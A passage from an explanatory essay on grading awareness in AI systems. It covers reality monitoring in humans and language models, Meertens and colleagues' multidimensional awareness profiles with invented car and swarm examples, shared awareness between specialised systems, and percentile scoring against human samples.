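Brain scans have since linked the total to a particular region. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues had people look for faint stripes while imagining stripes. According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*, the study had 26 participants, and a real pattern appeared half of the time. The stronger the activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, the more likely people were to say the pattern was real, whether or not it was. When they judged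 a pattern real, activity in the anterior insula increased along with activity in the fusiform gyrus, and the insula's activity may reflect the decision itself.

Gemma's results are similar in that stronger planted content was more often mistaken for something seen. The effect of wording also has a human parallel. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the threshold depends on context, and that Perky's participants in 1910 attributed real pictures to imagination partly because they had little reason to expect a projector. The sentence about thoughts being separate from the image may have influenced Gemma in a similar way.

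But strength alone doesn't explain Gemma's reports, because they also depended on where the concept entered. And people make these mistakes mainly with patterns they can barely see, whereas Gemma reported pizzas in a clear photograph.

That contrast isn't a fair measure of whether people or models are better at reality monitoring, because imagining a pizza doesn't change the signals from the eyes, while an injection into the image tokens changes the model's equivalent of those signals. The closest human experiment would be to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and ask people whether things seem more real, and nobody yet knows how well they would do. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that Dijkstra's group plans to try this but considers it technically very difficult.

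### Source errors without an injection

The injection study tested six models, all of them open, and the positive result comes from only one, Gemma. That result was obtained with a favourable prompt and concepts that are all concrete objects. Gemma's size may not explain its success, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters in total, though it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

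The intervention is also artificial, since nobody adds "airplane" to a model's activations in normal use. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether ordinary hallucinations arise in the same way. A mirage could be a natural case if the model forms an internal picture of the missing image, but this is a conjecture.

Asking a model to imagine something comes closer to what people do. The researchers had Gemma write a fixed sentence about a picture while imagining another object, and its activations moved towards that object's direction. They didn't test whether Gemma then reported seeing the imagined object. That test would be the most direct counterpart to the human experiments.

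Models make source errors even without interference, at least with words. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models word pairs to copy and single words to pair with a word of their own. When asked immediately where the second word came from, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of about 76% of the words they had been given but only 38% of their own. Most had a d′ near 0, meaning they could barely tell the two sources apart, and their answers mainly reflected a tendency to call everything external. People have the same bias in similar tasks but score well above chance.

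Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of about 2.0 in the shorter version of the task. Feedback on whether each answer was right raised this to about 2.3. But the AUROC of its confidence was then 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it had the source wrong.

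## Grading awareness: profiles, a robot swarm and human baselines

Llama 3.3 70B was good at telling where words came from but bad at judging its own answers, so neither "aware" nor "unaware" describes it well. Meertens and colleagues would score the two abilities separately and record them in an awareness profile. They call their proposal scaffolding for other researchers to build on. They show profiles only for hypothetical systems: a swarm of delivery robots, a gripper for farm work and a network that classifies medical images.

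### Four requirements

Meertens and colleagues require an evaluation to suit the system's domain, cover several dimensions, and work at any scale. It should also predict how well the system will do its tasks and measure abilities that other systems might share.

They compare testing AI systems from different domains to testing a crow and an octopus. Crows live in groups and octopuses live mostly alone, so they need to notice different things. An experimenter who gave both animals the same test might learn only which animal the test suited. A test written for a language model could be just as unsuitable for a delivery robot.

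The case for grading awareness on several dimensions comes partly from medicine. Researchers who study disorders of consciousness have increasingly stopped ranking patients on a single scale, because patients differ in more than one way. Machines do too, since a car may locate every obstacle around it without detecting that one of its sensors has failed.

Testing one firefighting drone reveals little about what the whole swarm can do, but treating every collection of programs as a single agent can also mislead. Meertens and colleagues would therefore leave open at the start which scale to assess. The University of Sheffield's *Swarm Awareness project* studies a case that makes sense only at the larger scale. Each robot has a noisy estimate of the state of the swarm, the estimates may disagree, and the robots have to reach a consensus. Sometimes the swarm must also settle whether it has already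 made a decision, which resembles a second-order judgement, although no single robot makes it.

The last requirement concerns the difference between a task, such as carrying a box to bay 4, and an ability, such as finding one's way around a warehouse. José Hernández-Orallo has argued that testers should judge specialised systems by their tasks and general ones by their abilities. Meertens and colleagues reply that many specialised systems work in changing surroundings, where they can't do their tasks without more general abilities.

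They base their idea of an ability on work by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. A system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under suitable conditions, and if its success isn't a coincidence. Suppose a car always slows down in the artificial fog of a test tunnel, but only because its software has learned to recognise the tunnel. The car will pass every test and then fail in fog on an open road. A single failure can also mislead, because a system can perform below its competence.

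### From a dimension to a score

Meertens and colleagues suggest five dimensions, chosen mainly with robots in mind.

| Dimension | What the system keeps track of | Example of an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Distance, direction and other spatial relations | Mapping a building and finding its own position on the map |
| Temporal | Duration, order and change | Anticipating when something will happen |
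| Metacognitive | Its own processing | Deciding when to seek more information or opt out |
| Agentive | The actions open to it, and their limits | Adjusting its movements to those of another agent |
| Self-awareness | Its own physical state | Recognising that a part is damaged |

Self-awareness here means little more than a sense of one's body, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. An example is a soft robot whose sensors let it "imagine" its own position when it can't see.

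The list is provisional. A 2026 conference abstract, *Can awareness be fairly evaluated across artificial systems?*, keeps the same five dimensions but describes agentive awareness in terms of goals, intentions and the link between actions and their outcomes. Meertens and colleagues expect that social or cultural dimensions might matter more for language models. Any dimension must come in degrees, be distinct enough from the others to warrant its own tests, and help explain how systems differ.

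Testers choose a dimension, name the abilities that belong to it, design tasks that test each ability, and score the results. The abilities stay the same across systems, but the tasks can change. Psychologists already work this way with animals. Many species can pull a string to bring food within reach, for example, and experimenters adapt the set-up to beaks or hands.

Because a single task can mislead, Meertens and colleagues want a set of tasks for each ability, scored on measures such as these:

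- **Reliability:** whether the system succeeds consistently when testers repeat the task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when something disturbs or degrades its working.
- **Flexibility:** whether it succeeds in conditions that are new to it.

### An invented example: noticing a bad view

Meertens and colleagues leave the details of tasks and scores to others, so this example is invented. Testers want to grade how well two cars, A and B, detect that fog, glare or dirt on the lens is obscuring their cameras' view. For reliability, they repeat a standard version of each condition. For robustness, they also switch off one of the cameras. For flexibility, they use versions that the developers never trained the cars on, such as fog lit by street lamps, glare from snow and a crust of road salt.

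Each score in the table comes from 100 drives, half with a bad view and half with a clear one. A drive counts as correct if the car raises an alarm for a bad view or stays silent for a clear one. A car that always raised an alarm would score 50%.

| Car | Condition | Reliability | Robustness | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fog | 96% | 80% | 52% |
| A | Glare | 97% | 88% | 79% |
| A | Dirt | 99% | 96% | 93% |
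| B | Fog | 89% | 87% | 85% |
| B | Glare | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| B | Dirt | 88% | 87% | 85% |

Both cars average 86.7%, so a single score would make them look equal. But car A does no better than chance in unfamiliar fog, which would matter to a buyer who lives near the sea. A developer who tested only the standard versions would rate car A above car B.

The 52% score doesn't show whether Car A tends to miss fog or raise false alarms. It could score 52% by noticing 4 of the 50 foggy views and staying silent on 48 of the 50 clear ones, or by raising an alarm on 49 of the foggy views and 47 of the clear ones. Testers should therefore report hits and false alarms separately. They should also report the uncertainty, which is about 10 percentage points either way for a score near 50% from 100 drives. Car B's small differences between conditions are not meaningful at this sample size.

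The table covers only one ability. A profile would need similar tests of the car's other abilities, such as estimating how far it can see or recognising that its brakes are worn.

### The robot swarm

In *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems*, Lee, Meertens and colleagues (2025) give some experimental evidence of how useful such abilities are. They tested a robot swarm, with and without certain abilities, in a scenario where it moved goods around a site. For spatial awareness, the robots knew either which quadrant a box was in or its exact location. For bodily awareness, they could either detect that they had a fault or diagnose it.

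Meertens and colleagues report that the swarm did not perform most efficiently with exact locations and full diagnosis, the highest levels of each. They conclude that it may sometimes be better for a system to be only as aware as its job requires. They don't give the size of the difference or a reason for it.

One possible reason is that information takes time to collect and share. Jones and Hauert (2024), in *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms*, built a system in which robots work out their place in the swarm from local sightings and the messages they exchange. They designed it to need little bandwidth and computing, and examined the trade-offs between its performance and its use of these resources.

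Two kinds of information can each speed up a robot swarm but help less when combined, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose that fetching a box takes 60 seconds when the robots know only its quadrant and can detect faults but not diagnose them. Exact locations save 10 seconds of searching but add 4 seconds of communication, which reduces the time to 54 seconds. Diagnosis alone saves 5 seconds of standing still but adds 3 seconds of communication, which reduces the time to 58. If using both overloads the radio link, so that communication takes 14 seconds instead of 7, the swarm needs 60 − 15 + 14 = 59 seconds. That is slower than a swarm with exact locations and simple fault detection. Crowding could have a similar effect if robots that all know a box's exact location get in one another's way.

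The finding is a good reason not to use profiles to rank systems, but it comes from one swarm and one kind of work. It also concerns only efficiency. A technician who has to repair a stopped robot would probably want a diagnosis even if it slowed the other robots down.

Li and colleagues view extra awareness more favourably, arguing that more aware systems tend to behave more intelligently. Both claims could be true, because a tendency across many systems doesn't guarantee that a particular swarm will work faster when its designers give it more information.

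Lee and colleagues also assumed that the robots had a given kind of awareness and measured how it affected their work, whereas Meertens and colleagues want a profile to show whether a system has that awareness at all. To test this in the swarm, testers might move the boxes without warning and see whether the robots still found them.

### Awareness shared between specialised systems

Robots in a swarm usually have a common way of exchanging information. Deroy, Bacciu and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Awareness Across Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, consider the harder case of specialised systems with different designs, such as drones from rival manufacturers that have to share airspace.

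They want an alternative to the common belief that AI has to become general, and perhaps conscious, to progress. They argue that specialised systems use less energy than general ones, even with the same number of parameters, and are easier for people to oversee. For example, a government can decide when border officers may use face recognition, but it is harder to regulate a system that also makes medical and military decisions. Specialised systems have trouble coordinating, though, and two drones may collide because neither has information about what the other will do next.

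Deroy and colleagues think consciousness wouldn't solve this. On most theories, the main function of consciousness is to bring information together within one organism, so making each drone conscious wouldn't inform it about the others' plans. The drones need to exchange the right information at the right time, which Deroy and colleagues call shared awareness.

They contrast shared awareness with consciousness in several ways. An experience is private to the person who has it, whereas all members of a group have the same access to what they share. Shared awareness can also be brief, lasting only while two drones are near each other. It can be selective too, since a robot might share its position with its neighbours, its battery level with a controller and its confidence with a user.

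Part of their case is now out of date. In 2024 they could point out that language models often needed extra training to do well in a particular field, but general models have since improved a great deal, as GPT-6 Sol's results on medical questions show. Their argument about coordination doesn't depend on the need for extra training, because general systems will also have to share roads and airspace with one another.

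Shared awareness is hard to test because it may appear only when systems need it. Two drones flying far apart might exchange no information, and a tester could wrongly conclude that they can't. She would have to put them on crossing paths to test whether they can share information.

### Other ways to divide awareness

Li and colleagues divide awareness into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness (of other agents and social norms) and situational awareness (of the surroundings). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), covers all of human cognition and includes metacognition as one of ten faculties. The table shows where some abilities belong in each scheme, judging by the definitions.

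| Ability | Meertens and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an answer is right | Metacognitive | Metacognition | Metacognition |
| Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | Metacognitive | Self-awareness | Metacognition |
| Detecting a fault in one's own body | Self-awareness | Self-awareness | No clear place |
| Locating a box | Spatial | Situational awareness | Perception |
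| Working out what another agent intends | Metacognitive | Social awareness | Social cognition |

Two studies could therefore both report a score for "self-awareness" but have tested quite different things. Meertens and colleagues count a robot's detection of a broken wheel as self-awareness. Li and colleagues would also count a chatbot's knowledge of its identity and limits, and they acknowledge that some researchers treat self-awareness as part of metacognition. The choice of categories depends partly on the systems being studied. Social awareness is more useful for describing a chatbot, which constantly interacts with people, than a farm gripper.

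Li and colleagues also warn that the results of current tests can depend on the prompt, as mirage rates did, so a score from a single prompt would be weak evidence under any of these schemes.

Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, also use profiles, but of consciousness, with awareness as one component. Like doctors, they distinguish awareness from wakefulness. Patients in a vegetative state can be awake without being aware, and dreamers are aware while asleep. Their minimum conditions for awareness are that a system can select relevant information and that it uses this information intentionally to reach its goals.

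Evers and colleagues apply this to a robot that has two ways of choosing an action and a controller that switches between them. The robot can plan ahead with a model of what its actions will lead to, which is flexible but takes a lot of computing, or it can use a more rigid method that is based on past rewards and needs less computing. The researchers say that the robot has, in a sense, some elements of awareness because it selects what matters for its goals. They don't accept that it acts intentionally, since its designers set its rewards and nothing indicates that it has a drive of its own.

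On their account, two profiles can differ in shape without one being higher or lower than the other. Bats, for instance, can use echolocation, which people can't. Their comparison of a person with an AI system is speculative, but they describe Irwin's attempt to fill in profiles for animals from observation. He recorded three kinds of behaviour in twelve species and scored how frequent, varied and dynamic each kind was.

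Evers and colleagues disagree most with Meertens and colleagues about what a score means. Evers and colleagues write that if a system scores above zero on any dimension, we may conclude that it has some consciousness. That conclusion depends on which dimensions are included, and they discuss lists that include reasoning and learning while leaving open whether all of these are dimensions of consciousness or only of cognition. If they are dimensions of cognition, a program that scores above zero on reasoning has shown only that it can reason. Meertens and colleagues avoid this problem because they draw no conclusions about consciousness from a profile.

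### Scoring a system against a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues score a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms. Besides metacognition, the faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Their formats should vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. The testers then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out where the system's score falls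 among the people's scores for each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some everyday tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th-percentile standard to requiring a system to beat the best person, because it is hard to estimate how uncertain the highest score is.

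They divide metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. Knowledge includes knowing one's limitations and habits. Monitoring includes judging whether an answer is right, noticing errors, and judging where information came from, which covers reality monitoring. Control includes correcting errors and choosing how to learn.

No real system has such a profile yet, as far as published work shows. The three profiles in the framework are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition still lack good tests. When Google published its announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, it also launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, where people could design tests for five abilities.

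Whoever fills in the first profile will have to interpret the percentiles carefully, because people aren't equally good at everything. In Cash and colleagues' trivia task, people's confidence didn't separate their right answers from their wrong ones at all. A model could beat most people on such a task even if its confidence gave users almost no warning of its errors. The percentile should therefore appear next to the model's raw score.

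Noise in the human scores causes another difficulty. In Rahnev's data, people's M-ratios agreed only at 0.42 from one day to another, even with 400 trials per estimate. Suppose that this number is the share of the variation between people that is real and that the scores follow a bell curve. A system as good as a person at the true 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. Noise widens the spread of human scores, so among them the system is only

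1.64 × √0.42 ≈ 1.06

standard deviations above the average, even if testers measure the system itself precisely. That is about the 86th percentile. With 50 trials per person, agreement was 0.16, and the same system would come out at about the 74th. An unusually poor system would likewise look closer to normal than it is. Burnell and colleagues ask testers to report uncertainty from poor tasks, from tests that measure the wrong thing, and from randomness in a system's answers. For metacognition, they would need to add the noise in the human scores.

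A system's score also depends on the tools it may use. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But they note that a system that looks up a date with a search engine isn't showing its memory, and they want testers to consider this for each test. The same problem arose in BabyVision, when Kimi K3 used code to help solve visual puzzles.

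A human sample also can't provide a scale for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give perception by lidar as an example and leave such abilities to later versions. Meertens and colleagues go further and doubt that "human-level" is a useful goal, partly because the phrase suggests a single scale. Reporting ten separate percentiles addresses part of that objection. But the percentiles would still be of little use for assessing a swarm's ability to agree on its own state, since no individual person does anything comparable.

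### Objections and replies

**Overlapping dimensions.** A robot that tracks a moving object uses information about both space and time, so a tester might count the same success twice. Meertens and colleagues accept that their dimensions will often overlap in practice. They reply that the two are still separable, because a network could learn to detect how long something lasts without any spatial input. If some dimensions always rose and fell together, they would treat that as a discovery about how those kinds of awareness depend on each other. This reply is fair for research but less helpful to a buyer, who may not realise that two high scores reflect the same ability.

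**The weights are arbitrary.** Nobody has shown how much flexibility is worth compared with reliability. In the invented example, car A leads car B by 89% to 87% if reliability counts for half the score and the other two measures for a quarter each. If flexibility counts for half instead, B leads by 86% to 84%. Meertens and colleagues don't discuss weights directly, but they assess each dimension independently, so nobody has to decide how much spatial awareness makes up for poor metacognition.

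But the same problem arises within each dimension, because a single score for metacognitive awareness still has to combine several abilities, tasks and measures. Burnell and colleagues face the same choice and suggest item response theory, a statistical method that estimates an ability from which questions a system gets right and how hard those questions are. This replaces some hand-picked weights with estimates from data, but someone still has to choose the questions. Publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights.

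**Reliance on behaviour.** A system can do the right thing for the wrong reason, as the text-only model did when it answered questions about X-rays it couldn't see. Meertens and colleagues admit that their approach is close to behaviourism, the school of psychology that relied on observable behaviour. They call this a choice of method and don't deny that mechanisms matter. A drone swarm and a language model probably achieve similar things in different ways, and requiring a particular mechanism from the start could unfairly rule out one of them. Burnell and colleagues make the same choice.

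Varied tasks can rule out many tricks, but they can't always show where a correct answer came from. Experimenters can learn more by switching an ability off to see what gets worse, which Meertens and colleagues also recommend, or by changing a model's activations, as Lindsey did. A profile could include this evidence alongside the behavioural scores without requiring it.

**Different tasks for different systems.** If a swarm and a medical network take different tests, their scores may not be comparable. Meertens and colleagues reply that testers can change the surface details of a task while still testing the same ability with the same measures, as with the string-pulling animals. They concede that psychologists still argue about whether these adapted tests measure the same ability in every species. They are most confident about comparing versions of one system or systems of similar design,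 and least confident about comparing machines with animals or people.

Testers could check the match by making both tasks harder in the same way, such as by gradually blurring a drone's camera images and a medical scan. If both systems opted out more often as their accuracy fell, that would be some evidence that the two tasks measured the same kind of monitoring. It wouldn't make a score of 80% on one test equivalent to 80% on the other.

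Meertens and colleagues don't count a thermostat as aware, although it seems to satisfy a loose definition of awareness. They argue that it lacks abilities in their sense, however dependably it switches on the heating, because it can't adapt its response, cope with varied conditions or combine the temperature with information from elsewhere.

This works for a simple thermostat, but a harder case is one that learns when people are at home, ignores a sensor next to a hot oven and reports its own faults. It adapts to some changes and combines several sources of information, so it might deserve low scores for temporal awareness and self-awareness. Meertens and colleagues don't say how much adaptation is enough, and a graded measure may have no exact point at which awareness begins.
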